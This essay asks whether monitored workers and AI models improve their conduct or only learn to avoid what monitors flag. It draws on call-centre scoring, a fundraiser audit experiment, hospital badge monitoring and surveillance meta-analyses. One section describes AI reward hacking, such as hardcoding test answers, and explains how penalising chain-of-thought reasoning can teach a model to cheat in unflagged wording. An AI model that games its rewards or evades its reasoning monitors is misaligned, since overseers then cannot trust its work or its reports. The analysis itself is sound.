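# Do monitored people and AI models behave better, or only learn what the monitor flags?

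## What would count as better conduct, and how to test for it

Employers use software to analyse what their workers say on the job, as social media companies do with their users' posts and AI developers do with the text their models write. The software flags or scores certain language, a penalty or reward often follows, and the flagged language usually becomes rarer. The people or models may have started to behave better, or they may be doing the same things in words the software misses.

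Burger King was testing headsets with a voice assistant called Patty in 500 US restaurants, Durbin reported in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (2026). Patty gives workers recipes and alerts managers when stock runs low. It can also register when workers say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share that with managers. Burger King described this as coaching, denied that it was scoring individuals, and called the key words one signal among many. By contrast, Co-op Legal Services in Britain uses AI to score its staff's calls against more than 50 criteria, according to Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026).

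Suppose the number of thank-yous at one restaurant doubles over three months. Customers may be getting friendlier service, or the workers may have learned to say "thank you" near a microphone, in the same flat voice and with the same wait at the window. The rising count is consistent with both explanations, as a falling count of rude phrases would be.

A monitor, in what follows, is any person, rule list or AI system that reads or hears what someone produces and flags or scores it. Patty is one, and so is a supervisor who listens in on calls. Burger King cares about hospitality, which nobody can count, so its monitor counts a proxy: something measurable that stands in for the thing its owner cares about. Conduct change means a real change in the behaviour that the owner wants to govern, one that holds whether or not anyone is watching. Surface adaptation means a change in the wording or signals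 that the monitor reads, while the behaviour underneath stays the same. (Psychologists of service work draw a related line between surface acting, which is displaying an emotion, and deep acting, which is trying to feel it.)

Call-centre scripts show how courteous a worker can be without helping anyone. Fortune (2016) printed a sample in which a cable company's representative thanks a Mrs. Lewis for being a customer for five years, apologises, talks about their own family's fondness for films and sport, claims to share her frustration, and then asks whether she is calling because her cable is not working, which she has already said. A monitor that checks replies against a list of polite phrases would give this one a very high score.

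Behaviour can also move to where the monitor can't observe it, which is called displacement. A salesperson who isn't allowed to promise a refund on the recorded line can ring the customer back from a private phone and promise it there. The recorded line can then be free of violations even though the salesperson still makes the promise.

### What a fall in flags can mean

Leave false alarms aside for a moment. The number of flags is then the number of bad calls multiplied by the monitor's recall, which is the share of actual misconduct that it catches:

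flags = misconduct × recall

Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 calls involve misconduct, and its monitor catches 80% of them, raising 160 flags. The company introduces penalties, and the monitor raises 60 flags in the next 1,000 calls. That count depends on both the number of bad calls and the share the monitor catches, and the company knows neither. There may have been 75 bad calls, with the monitor still catching 80%. There may still have been 200, with the monitor catching only 30% because workers found wording it misses. Or the drop may be partly due to better conduct and partly due to changed wording, with 120 bad calls and 50% of them caught.

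An independent audit can distinguish these. Auditors who do not know which calls the monitor flagged listen to a random sample, say 200 of the 1,000, and judge each one. On average, they would find the following.

| What happened | Bad calls in 1,000 | Recall | Bad calls in the sample | Of these, unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct improved | 75 | 80% | 15 | 3 |
| Only the wording changed | 200 | 30% | 40 | 28 |
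| Some of each | 120 | 50% | 24 | 12 |

The sample contains about 12 flagged calls in every row, and only the calls that the monitor passed distinguish one row from another. A company that reviews only its flagged calls, to check that the flags were fair, therefore can't tell which row it is in.

With a sample of 200 calls, chance would spread the count over roughly 9 to 21 if conduct had fully improved and 16 to 32 if it had partly improved, so a count of 18 would fit either. If the company trusts its flags, it would learn more by drawing all 200 from the 940 unflagged calls. The expected counts are then about 3 for improved conduct, 13 for the mixed case and 30 for changed wording, and the ranges for the first two barely overlap.

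Flags can also fall when workers avoid false alarms. If the monitor wrongly flags 5% of the 800 clean calls, it raises 40 extra flags. Workers can avoid those flags by dropping harmless phrases, but this doesn't improve their conduct, since nothing was wrong with those calls.

The US government faces the same ambiguity in health insurance. It pays private insurers according to the diagnoses they report for their members, and some insurers report diagnoses that they should not, a practice called upcoding. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, put the cost to taxpayers at more than $12 billion a year. They proved that the rate at which an insurer reports a diagnosis cannot show how willing it is to inflate its figures, unless one also knows the true rate. In their example, one insurer has a true rate of 5% and reports 10%, while another has a true rate of 12%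 and reports about 14%, so the insurer with the higher reported rate inflates less. They can still rank insurers by estimating what each would have reported for comparable patients.

Chang and colleagues also warn that audits may not scale and often overlook fraud, and this applies to the call centre too. Auditors will miss some bad calls. If they catch 90% of them both before and after the penalties, the two periods can still be compared, but not if the new wording fools the auditors too. Auditing the recorded line also can't detect refunds that staff promise from private phones.

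### Why the same score can help or harm

Economists and computer scientists have worked out when rewarding measured performance should improve the work and when it should produce something else. Their models make the simplifying assumption that people just weigh effort against reward, but they are useful for deciding where to look for each result.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker with several tasks, where giving more attention to one makes it harder to attend to the others. A higher reward for one task therefore draws attention away from the rest. Their leading example is paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression to focus on the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who, in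 1989, passed test answers to students to improve her own rating.

The teacher who hands over the answers teaches nothing, while the one who drills basic skills does teach them but teaches less of something the test leaves out. A monitor can therefore bring a real improvement in what it measures and still make the overall work worse.

Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine a homeowner who hires a building contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The contractor's pay is S = αx + β, where x measures timeliness, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed sum. If the job is worth nothing to the homeowner when the contractor ignores the unmeasured qualities entirely, the best contract of this form sets α to zero and pays a flat fee. Any bonus would draw the contractor's attention to timeliness, since attention to anything else earns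 nothing. Under a flat fee, a contractor who does not mind working up to some limit is willing to divide that work as the homeowner prefers.

In that model, courtesy is unmeasured. A headset that counts thank-yous seems to measure it, but picks up only a few words and leaves tone, patience and getting the order right unmeasured.

Research on strategic classification, a related problem in computer science, examines how people change themselves, or what others can see of them, once they know how a rule will judge them. Early work treated all such change as cheating. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) instead examines which kinds of effort a scoring rule can bring about. In its example, a student can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet, and the teacher sees only the test and homework scores.

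Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 units to a student's test score, an hour of copying adds 3 units to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 units to both. Cheating and copying each raise one score faster than studying does, but matching an hour of study on both scores would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying. With the right weights on the two scores, the student's best plan is therefore to study the whole time. If cheating and copying instead add 5 units an hour, matching an hour of study takes only 48 minutes in total. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem implies that no grading scheme in which higher scores bring better grades will then get this student to study, so the teacher has to make cheating harder or measure something else.

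Costs are half of the matter. The other half is whether the scored feature has any influence on what the evaluator wants. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use the case of a company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source software. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who respond to the rule become better engineers. If good engineers merely happen to contribute more, applicants can add contributions and stay exactly as skilled as they were. Miller and colleagues define the improvement that a rule f brings about as

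I(f) = average of Y after people respond to f − average of Y before

where Y is the quality the evaluator cares about. If I(f) is above zero the rule encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. The resulting rule of thumb is that scoring a cause of the outcome invites improvement, while scoring something that only correlates with it invites gaming.

The rule of thumb has exceptions, and Miller and colleagues give one. Suppose attention to the customer produces good service, and good service produces thank-yous as a by-product. A score based only on thank-yous rewards the by-product. But a worker may find it easier to say thank you convincingly while paying attention than to keep repeating the phrase by rote. The easiest way to raise the score is then to serve customers better, so the score improves conduct even though thank-yous don't cause good service.

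*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) raises the more basic difficulty that sorting visible features into causes and correlates is sometimes meaningless, because the same feature can rise whether or not the hidden quality behind it has improved. A worker's tone score on a call may go up because they have learned to calm people down, or because they have learned to speak slowly.

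The passing threshold can also affect whether people improve or manipulate their scores. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a case where manipulation takes less effort than improvement but tends to raise a person's score by less. In the model, a company that expects manipulation sets a stricter threshold, which manipulation is less likely to clear, and more people choose to improve.

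None of this lets an employer predict the effect of a score from its design alone. Miller and colleagues proved that designing rules that bring improvement is at least as hard as working out the causal relationships among the features and the outcome. Few companies know those relationships for courtesy, so they have to look at what happened after the score was introduced.

### Three tests

An outcome test checks conduct with a measure that the monitor does not use and that nobody uses to score the worker. For technical support, it might be the share of customers who call again within a week about the same fault. The test applies the definition of improvement, which requires Y to change and not only the score. Miller and colleagues mention a case where Y did not improve. The evidence suggests that rewarding workers for punctuality does not raise productivity, though one might expect it to.

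The outcome can change for reasons unrelated to conduct. If the company replaces a faulty router, repeat calls will drop whatever the workers say, so the test needs a comparison group of similar workers without the monitor. The outcome can also stay the same even when conduct changes, because a worker can stop insulting callers without fixing any more routers. Good outcome measures also tend to become unreliable over time. Once managers notice that repeat calls are informative and add them to the scorecard, workers have a reason to discourage customers from ringing back.

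A removal test checks whether the behaviour lasts when monitoring stops or fails. It needs another way to measure the behaviour, such as recordings that auditors score later. The workers must also know that the monitor is off, because otherwise nothing has changed from their point of view.

Behavior that continues after a monitor is removed can be misleading. Workers who have repeated a phrase for a year may keep using it out of habit, with no more warmth than before. Relapse is also ambiguous, because the monitor may still have improved behavior while it was present. A driver who slows down only for a speed camera does drive more slowly past it, which makes pedestrians there safer. That is more than surface adaptation, even though the change doesn't last when nobody is watching.

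A second-monitor test checks whether the improvement also appears on a different monitor that nobody has adapted to. For example, a company could run recordings from before and after the penalties through another supplier's software. Kleinberg and Raghavan's example of a student shows why this should work. Studying raises both exam and homework scores, while each form of cheating raises only one. In their restaurant example, an owner can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food brings in both good reviews and visitors.

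Checking with a second monitor can fail if it is too similar to the first. If both count polite words, both will show progress at a restaurant where only the words have changed. A monitor that differs too much may measure something else and miss a real improvement. Once the second monitor's verdicts have consequences, those it monitors will adapt to it too. Kleinberg and Raghavan doubt that secrecy is a robust defence, because people can work out a good deal about a rule by watching its decisions.

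The tests go wrong for different reasons, so they give stronger evidence together. The new router can improve the outcome test's results without any change in the workers' conduct, but it should not affect how another supplier's software rates their tone. And if two monitors share a blind spot, customers can still ring back about problems that both monitors missed.

### How the question reaches AI models

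The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* describes a reasoning model as an AI model that solves problems by breaking them into smaller steps. The model works through these steps in text before it answers or acts. This text is called its chain of thought, and a monitor can read it much as a supervisor can listen to a call. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

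Those scores are proxies too. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing tests as a proxy for working code. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. The full report, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes AI systems that write a test's expected answers directly into their code, so the program passes without solving the problem.

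Developers can also score a model's chain of thought, as OpenAI did when it penalised a coding model for reasoning about cheating. If cheating attempts that avoid flagged wording score higher than openly cheating ones, training makes the unflagged wording more common, even if the model has no wish to deceive. Honest work can become more common instead if honest attempts score higher still and the model produces enough of them during training.

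## Telephone fundraisers whose audit rates were secretly changed

In 1994 a large telephone fundraising company in the United States employed callers at 16 sites to ask for charitable donations. It paid them a base salary plus a bonus based on how many pledges they reported. Donations took weeks and sometimes months to arrive, so the company paid the bonuses first, and its computers couldn't link an unpaid pledge to the caller who had reported it. A caller could therefore earn more by reporting pledges that nobody had made.

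To discourage this, managers at headquarters phoned a share of the donors within hours to check that they had pledged. Each week the company told callers and their supervisors which pledges had failed the check, and deducted those from the callers' bonus pay. Because donors sometimes change their minds, the company rarely punished callers further, but it could fire a caller with an unusually large number of suspicious pledges. *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues, 2002) analysed what happened when the company varied these checks without telling the callers.

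Calling donors back is a better check than using a headset that counts thank-yous. Donors know whether they pledged, so a caller can't hide a false pledge by wording the report differently. Because callers can do little to satisfy this check without reporting honestly, it is easier to see how far their honesty depended on being checked.

### The experiment

Each call-back cost as much as the original call, and the chief executive wanted to make as few as possible. Over 60 weeks, the company cut the rate at every site from 25% of pledges to 15% and then to 10%, and kept weekly records of the results. Then, on June 1, it began a 14-week experiment in which it cut the rate to 5% at 12 sites. It used the savings to raise the true rate to 25% at the other four, but passed on only a random part of the results there. At a site with an observed rate of 2%, callers saw about as many deductions as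 if headquarters had phoned only 2% of the donors.

Neither the callers nor their immediate supervisors knew about any of this. The observed rates at the four sites were as follows.

| Site | Just before the experiment | First eight weeks | Remaining weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The company held the true call-back rate at 25% at these sites and changed only the rate that callers could observe, so the chance of catching a false pledge stayed the same. If headquarters found more false pledges at one site, the callers there were making more of them.

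### What the callers did

The company sorted failed pledges into two kinds. It called a pledge suspicious if the phone number was disconnected, or if the person who answered denied pledging or had only wanted information. It treated the failure as the caller's bad luck if the donor had changed their mind or wanted to cancel.

In the week after a site had an observed rate of zero, its ratio of suspicious to verified pledges was about 0.03 higher than under an observed rate of 25%, a large increase given that the average ratio was only 0.02. At the four experimental sites, the increase was only 0.006 to 0.008 under observed rates of 2%, 5% and 10%, which suggests that even a small chance of a check prevented most of the extra cheating. Across all 16 sites, however, the increase was 0.019 at an observed rate of 5%, well above the increase at 2%, so it did not fall steadily as the observed rate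 rose.

Nagin and colleagues also followed 156 callers who had filled in a survey at the four sites. At site D, where the observed rate was zero, headquarters found that the 39 callers had 81 suspicious pledges between them in the second week of the experiment and 124 in the third. Twenty-one of those callers had at least one in the second week, which headquarters did not report. They averaged 5.3 suspicious pledges the following week, while the other 18 averaged 0.7. Across the four sites, each unreported suspicious pledge in the second week was followed by about 1.27 suspicious pledges in the third.

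The cancelled pledges suggest that a chance run of unreliable donors doesn't explain the rise in suspicious pledges at site D. Honest callers get cancellations too, and a caller gains nothing by having more of them, so unusually unreliable donors should have raised cancellations along with suspicious pledges. Cancellations fell from 40 to 27. Callers at site D who had got away with a cancellation in the second week also had fewer in the third than callers who hadn't. Cancellations may not be pure luck, since a caller who bullies people into pledging will probably see more of them, but in that case the fall suggests that site D's callers weren't pushing any harder either.

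The figure of 1.27 is harder to interpret, because a caller who cheats every week will have many unreported false pledges in one week and many more in the next, whether or not getting away with them changed the caller's behavior. Site D also looked unusual early on. Its 39 callers already had 81 suspicious pledges in the second week, compared with 90 for the 117 callers at the other three sites, and Nagin and colleagues thought nobody could know about the change until that week was over.

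The later weeks help, because the company moved the zero rate from site D to site A. Over the whole experiment, each unreported suspicious pledge was followed by about 0.5 suspicious pledges the next week. That estimate fell to 0.15 when Nagin and colleagues compared each caller with the same caller in other weeks. They then used only the differences that came from the company's choice of observed rates, which a caller's own habits can't explain, and got estimates of 0.7 to 0.8. So reduced monitoring seems to have caused some of the cheating, though probably less than the first figure implies.

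Nagin and colleagues think the effect was largest at the start because some callers quickly worked out that the checks had stopped. In their rough calculation, a caller reports 120 good pledges and 4 false ones in a week, and 8% of the good ones wrongly look suspicious, which makes about 14 suspicious pledges. If headquarters phones one donor in ten, the chance that it finds none of these is about 0.25, so a caller with one such week has little reason to suspect a change. The chance that three such callers all have a week like this is only about 0.016 (0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25), so if they compared notes and found that they all had, they would have good reason to suspect that something had changed.

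### Why some cheated and others didn't

Many economists assume that workers are what Nagin and colleagues call rational cheaters, who cheat whenever they expect to gain by it. Sociologists and psychologists often give more weight to conscience. A caller who thinks of herself as honest may not even look for chances to cheat. Nagin and colleagues put both ideas into one condition. In slightly simplified notation, a caller will report another false pledge if

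b(1 − m) > δq(V − A)d + k

The left side is the gain. The bonus for a pledge is b, and the company checks a share m of pledges, so the caller can expect to keep b(1 − m).

The right side is the downside to the caller of one more false pledge. V − A is how much more the job is worth to the caller than the best alternative, d is how much one more false pledge raises the chance of dismissal, and q is the chance that the caller would otherwise stay in the job. The weight the caller gives to the future, δ, is so low for people with poor impulse control that the threat of dismissal hardly matters to them. Finally, k is the weight of the caller's conscience, which is close to zero for a rational cheater and larger than any bonus on offer for a very honest person.

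Callers with one suspicious pledge in the first week of the experiment earned about $41 a month more than callers with none, a difference of roughly 5% of average earnings.

If the checks stop completely and the caller knows it, m and d both fall to zero and the condition becomes b > k, so only conscience keeps the caller honest. Site D in effect tested the removal of checks, while hidden call-backs still recorded what callers did.

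Most of its callers did not take advantage. Only 16 of the 39 had more suspicious pledges in the third week than in the second. In the later weeks, across all four sites, the typical caller had almost none, while a caller at the 95th percentile had between 2.6 and 9.7 a week. The others were not necessarily honest by conviction. Some may not have noticed that the deductions had stopped, and a few may already have been cheating as much as they wanted to. Still, the job gave callers little reason for loyalty. Turnover was high, the pay was close to what many could get elsewhere, and they spoke to each donor only once.

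The survey asked callers whether the company cared about their well-being, whether it took advantage of them and whether it was a good place to work. Their answers may help explain who did respond. Each unreported suspicious pledge was followed by 0.89 suspicious pledges the next week among callers with a better opinion of the company than the median caller, and by 1.60 among those with a worse opinion.

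People who like their employer might cheat less because they value the job more, which would raise V − A, or because they would feel worse about cheating, which would raise k. If job value were the reason, callers who expected trouble finding an equivalent job should have been more careful. They were less careful, with 1.31 further suspicious pledges for each unreported one, against 0.73 for callers who thought they could easily find similar work. Nagin and colleagues therefore lean towards conscience as the explanation, though they describe the evidence as indirect. They speculate that some callers had poor job prospects because of problems with impulse control, which would also make them readier to cheat. Cheating may also have lowered some callers' opinion of the employer, because thinking badly of the employer helped them justify it.

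The condition treats k as fixed, but monitoring might change it. Nagin and colleagues mention the possibility that workers take heavy monitoring as a sign that their managers expect them to cheat, which weakens the motives that kept them honest. In that case, a worker could behave worse after monitoring ends than before it began. The fundraising experiment can't test this because it had no period before the company started phoning donors.

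### Hospital staff after the badges came off

*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats, Dai and colleagues, 2015) studied hand washing in 71 units at 42 hospitals. Caregivers wore radio badges that recorded whether they used a soap or sanitiser dispenser when they should have, and managers could see each person's record. The units switched the system on at different times over three years, which let the researchers separate its effect from wider changes such as a public hygiene campaign.

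Dispenser use rose from 28.4 times a day per bed to 46 when monitoring began, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. It kept rising until the 20th month, then fell, and after three years it was back to its first-month level, still far above the level before monitoring. The researchers calculated that at this rate of decline, it would take ten years to lose the whole gain. Staats and colleagues also found that units whose staff already washed their hands more improved more, even though they had less room to improve.

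Some units then dropped the badges, typically after about a year, when budgets ran out. RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016) gives the number as 12, while Staats and colleagues gave nine in their 2015 summary. Some of these hospitals still counted how often staff used the dispensers, without identifying who used them. Use there fell to 28.4 times a day per bed, below the 35 recorded before monitoring began. RFID Journal reports a smaller drop in compliance, from 46% to 44% of the occasions when staff should have washed their hands.

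The improvement didn't last once the badges were gone. It may have been real until then, since caregivers were using more sanitiser near patients, although dispenser counts don't measure how well anyone cleaned their hands. Surprisingly, staff ended up below their starting point, when one might expect a year of practice to leave at least some habit.

Dai, one of the researchers, suggested that fear of punishment had replaced the caregivers' own reasons for washing their hands, so when the fear went away, those reasons were weaker too. Economists call this crowding out, and in the fundraisers' condition it would mean that monitoring had lowered k. But Dai acknowledged in *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, from Washington University in St. Louis, that the researchers had no data on the underlying psychology. Staff may instead have concluded that management no longer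 cared about hand washing. The hospitals also didn't choose at random which units would stop monitoring, and a unit that runs out of money for badges may have other problems that reduce hand washing.

### Averages across many workplaces

We can't tell what monitoring usually does from one fundraising company and a few dozen hospital units. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, give a broader view, though they mostly cover performance and attitudes rather than false reports. They express the link between monitoring and an outcome as a correlation from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link.

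*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) pooled 73 samples with 17,512 people. In studies that compared monitored with unmonitored people, monitoring had a weak correlation of 0.11 with task performance, accounting for about 1% of the differences in it. The correlation with performance more broadly was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The final version, published in 2022, covered 94 samples and 23,461 people. Scientific American reported that it found no correlation between levels of monitoring and performance.

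In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) reached much the same conclusion from 70 samples. They expected monitoring to go with better performance, as an earlier meta-analysis had found, but the correlation was −0.01. Monitoring also went with slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as slacking or wasting the employer's resources (0.09). Siegel and colleagues suggest that workers may resent the distrust and retaliate. Another possible explanation is that companies monitor more closely where they already have a problem, in which case the monitoring didn't cause the misconduct.

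The findings probably differ from earlier work partly because the teams counted different things as monitoring. Carroll (2006) found a positive link with performance, but looked only at monitoring used to give workers feedback. In the 2020 analysis by Ravid and colleagues, the correlation between monitoring and task performance was 0.20 when the stated purpose was safety or record-keeping, 0.08 when it was appraisal, preventing losses or profit, and −0.05 when the employer gave no purpose. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is only suggestive, but an average over these categories will depend heavily on how many studies of each kind it includes.

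The studies also vary widely. In one laboratory experiment that Siegel and colleagues cite, undergraduates put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, which is very different from having phone calls recorded for years. Siegel and colleagues concluded that laboratory studies probably understate the links found in real workplaces. Ravid and colleagues estimated that the true correlation with task performance ranges from about −0.12 in some settings to 0.26 in others. An average near zero could therefore mean that monitoring helps in some workplaces and does harm in others, just as site D's average combined different results for callers who cheated and callers who didn't.

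Performance scores can improve while behavior gets worse. If the fundraising company had judged its callers only by reported pledges, removing the checks could have made them look more productive, because every undetected false pledge counted as a success. Workers can also raise an activity score without doing more work. Ravid told Scientific American that some people tap their keyboards from time to time while reading a book at lunch. A meta-analysis of performance would correctly record no gain from this.

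Some individual studies find better work under closer monitoring. The Association for Psychological Science's *Can Electronic Monitoring Improve Employee Performance?* describes research by Bhave on 248 call-centre workers. An outside company rated more than 4,200 of their calls, and workers whose supervisors monitored them more often got better ratings. In a second group of 204 workers, supervisors who monitored more gave higher performance ratings and reported more helpfulness towards colleagues, but no less web surfing or time on personal calls. The outside ratings are stronger evidence because the supervisors in the second group were judging people they had chosen to watch. But the outside company scored workers on things like sounding enthusiastic and following company protocol, which they can do without solving the customer's problem.

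## Call centres where software scores every conversation

Supervisors have time to listen to only a small share of a call centre's conversations. *AI in the Workplace Is Already Here. The First Battleground?* (Bannon, 2023) reports that a manager at the American cable company Comcast used to grade one or two of Chasity Miller's calls a week. Software can score every call. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) surveyed more than 700 British call-centre workers in November 2025 and found that 81.3% of those in telecoms and finance worked under constant voice recording. This typically includes sentiment analysis, in which software rates what people say as positive, negative or neutral.

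Union representatives at eight call centres told Pannini and Benassi that sentiment scores can change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%. This figure comes from the representatives, not from payroll records, and workers bring their complaints to them.

Co-op Legal Services, which advises on wills, probate and estates, became the best-known British case in October 2026, when the Guardian published a whistleblower's account of its scoring. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) summarises the account and the company's reply. An OpenAI system marks 50-odd aspects of each call as pass or fail and gives the call a percentage score. Managers use the results to analyse staff performance. One worker said this differed from a manager occasionally listening in, because the system monitored "absolutely every word that you say".

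The company replied that reviewing every conversation helps it keep standards consistent and coach its staff, and that human judgement remains central. It had received no formal complaints about the system, and its recent staff survey contained no criticism of it. That is some evidence about how staff feel, although people who fear for their jobs may not complain formally. It doesn't show whether clients get better advice. The company could check that by counting how many wills later need correcting.

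### How a call becomes a score

The software first transcribes the recording, and any mistakes carry over into every later step that uses the text. Workers interviewed for *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) said their system often failed when a customer had a strong accent or spoke Cantonese. It also sometimes froze during emotionally charged calls of more than 30 minutes, leaving them without a complete transcript. A monitor with this fault would miss parts of the calls in which a worker is most likely to lose patience.

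The simplest way to score a transcript is to search it for phrases. NICE's *Monitor Agent Phrases*, a help page from a large supplier of call-centre software, explains how an imaginary company could find workers who skip its scripted greeting. An analyst searches the worker's side of the call for "thank you for calling", "thanks for calling" and "how help", allowing a couple of words between "how" and "help". A call with none of these phrases counts as having an improper greeting. The search would flag a worker who cheerfully asks "Good morning, what's gone wrong?" but not one who mumbles "thanks for calling".

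Companies can also combine phrases into more complicated rules. *A combined approach to the analysis of speech conversations* (2022) describes a contact centre where staff built logical rules out of tags that the software had attached to transcripts. Such a system can check whether the outcome a worker entered for a call matches what was said, a test that is harder to pass by saying a polite phrase.

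Other software analyses the sound of the voice, including its pace, pitch and volume, and the length of silences. A TIME reporter tried a program called Cogito, which displays advice during the call. The advice was to speak faster, then to finish the thought and ask an open-ended question. Finally, a pink heart appeared with a reminder to think about how the customer was feeling.

Voice features have a mixed record. One of the workers in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* said the assistant's emotion tags were based only on volume and often labelled a customer's normal loudness as a bad attitude. NICE told Bannon that it had stopped measuring tone and pitch because they "fail to add meaningful value". Comcast, which used NICE's software, said it had switched those measures off because they didn't make the scores more accurate.

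Sentiment classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled. The company Voci used crowdsourced workers to label thousands of hours of audio as showing positive or negative emotion, according to Basic Income Today's *The robots are here, they're working in management*. A classifier trained this way predicts how those listeners would have judged a voice, so it can also learn their prejudices. Voci acknowledged that the labels were subjective but said that differences in tone and accent should even out across so much data. *A Deep Learning System for Sentiment Analysis of Service Calls* (2020) classifies each sentence separately, using both the words and the sound, because most calls contain both pleasant and unpleasant moments.

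A language model can score each call against a checklist. The company gives it the transcript and a list of questions, such as whether the worker explained what would happen next, and the model answers each one. If there are 50 questions of equal weight and the call passes 43, it scores 86%.

A checklist can draw distinctions that a phrase search can't. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, grades a worker's empathy in online chats as 1 if the reply is mechanical, 2 if it is general or templated, and 3 if it fits the customer's situation. "I'm sorry for the inconvenience" should therefore earn less than a reply that mentions an exam the customer missed because of a fault. The study scores separately whether the worker provided a solution.

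A transcript records only what the two people said, so even a very good reader can't learn more than that from it. If a worker tells a customer that an engineer will come tomorrow, the call can pass the question about next steps even if the worker never booked the visit. To find out, the company has to check the booking system or wait to see if the customer rings back.

### Two calls under a published formula

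Genesys, another large supplier, publishes the formula for its empathy score. According to Genesys' *Understand agent empathy analysis*, the software sorts each of the worker's phrases into empathetic, unhelpful or neutral, and then calculates

score = 100 × (E − U) / (E + U)

where E is the number of empathetic phrases and U is the number of unhelpful ones. The score runs from −100 to +100, and neutral phrases don't affect it.

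In an invented example, a customer calls because her broadband has been down for three days. The worker says they are sorry to hear about the problem, completely understand why she is upset, and appreciate her patience. The worker runs no tests and books no engineer, then ends the call with "Sorry that we couldn't help you". All four phrases closely match ones that Genesys lists as empathetic.

In the second call, the worker tests the line, finds that the router has failed and says, "There is nothing we can do with the old one, so I'm posting you a new one today." When the customer starts to protest about the cost, the worker says, "Okay, but you are not letting me explain. It's free." The customer sounds relieved, and the worker adds, "I'm glad to hear that." The router arrives the next morning and works. Genesys lists "There is nothing we can do" and "Okay but you are not letting me explain"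 as unhelpful, and "I'm glad to hear that" as empathetic.

| | Empathetic phrases | Unhelpful phrases | Score | Broadband working the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 4 | 0 | 100 | No |
| Second call | 1 | 2 | −33 | Yes |

Testing the line and posting the router were the two most useful things the second worker did, but they probably count as neutral and so add nothing to the score. The worker could raise the score to 60 by adding seven empathetic phrases, such as apologies, for a total of eight against two unhelpful ones. The customer would still get the same router on the same day.

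These scores depend on the software treating the phrases as it does in the published examples, and a good classifier might detect that "nothing we can do" leads straight into a solution. The formula also partly reflects service, because Genesys counts it as unhelpful when a worker lacks the knowledge to handle the issue. Genesys sells the score as a measure of empathy, which a company can combine with other measures. But it also suggests using the score to recognise and reward workers, and a worker can earn that reward more easily by using the right phrases than by learning to diagnose routers.

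### Showing a feeling and working to feel it

The worker in the first call may have felt nothing for the customer or felt terrible about being unable to help. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term emotional labour in 1979 for producing or suppressing feelings because a job requires it. A worker is surface acting when she puts on a warm voice for a caller she can't stand. She is deep acting when she tries to feel some sympathy, perhaps by imagining how frightening it would be to have no phone line while a parent is in hospital.

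Surface acting (faking an emotion) and deep acting (trying to feel it) seem to have different effects. In a 2011 meta-analysis, the psychologists Hülsheger and Schewe found that workers who did more surface acting tended to be more exhausted and less satisfied with their jobs. Deep acting had little connection with exhaustion and was associated with more satisfied customers. These are correlations, and workers who are already exhausted may lack the energy for deep acting.

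An employer who wants satisfied customers therefore has some reason to prefer deep acting. But a score that counts phrases can't distinguish it from surface acting, because a worker doing either can say "I completely understand". Surface acting takes less effort on any one call, so a worker with hundreds of calls has a reason to settle for it.

For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers about software that infers emotions from voices, faces or text. Only six knew that their employer used it. The other nine imagined it being added to the monitoring they already had, so they were predicting how they would behave.

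One of the six was a customer service representative whose software sent her a message asking her to smile more when she wasn't "perky enough". Another was a schoolteacher whose employer analysed her voice and face during remote lessons. She lowered her voice and controlled her expression so that the software wouldn't detect that she was stressed or disagreed with a lesson plan. Workers have always done this kind of surface acting for customers, but she was also doing it to hide her feelings from her employer.

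The same teacher said she came to feel that she wasn't allowed to have negative emotions at work, however well she hid them, because a bad day could lead to an investigation. A healthcare aide described something similar. The monitoring seems to have affected how they felt, so it is hard to say that they only changed what they showed. Roemmich and colleagues regard this as a harm to workers, though an employer might see it as the purpose of the software.

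The monitoring could also harm the service. One call-centre worker told Roemmich and colleagues that being monitored this way used up energy that staff could have put to better use. A social worker who had only imagined the software expected that she would have to watch her own reactions while trying to stay present for her clients. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem, in which attention to the measured task leaves less for everything else. But six people's accounts can't show how common this is, and nobody compared them with recordings of their work.

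### Do workers say the phrases to raise their scores?

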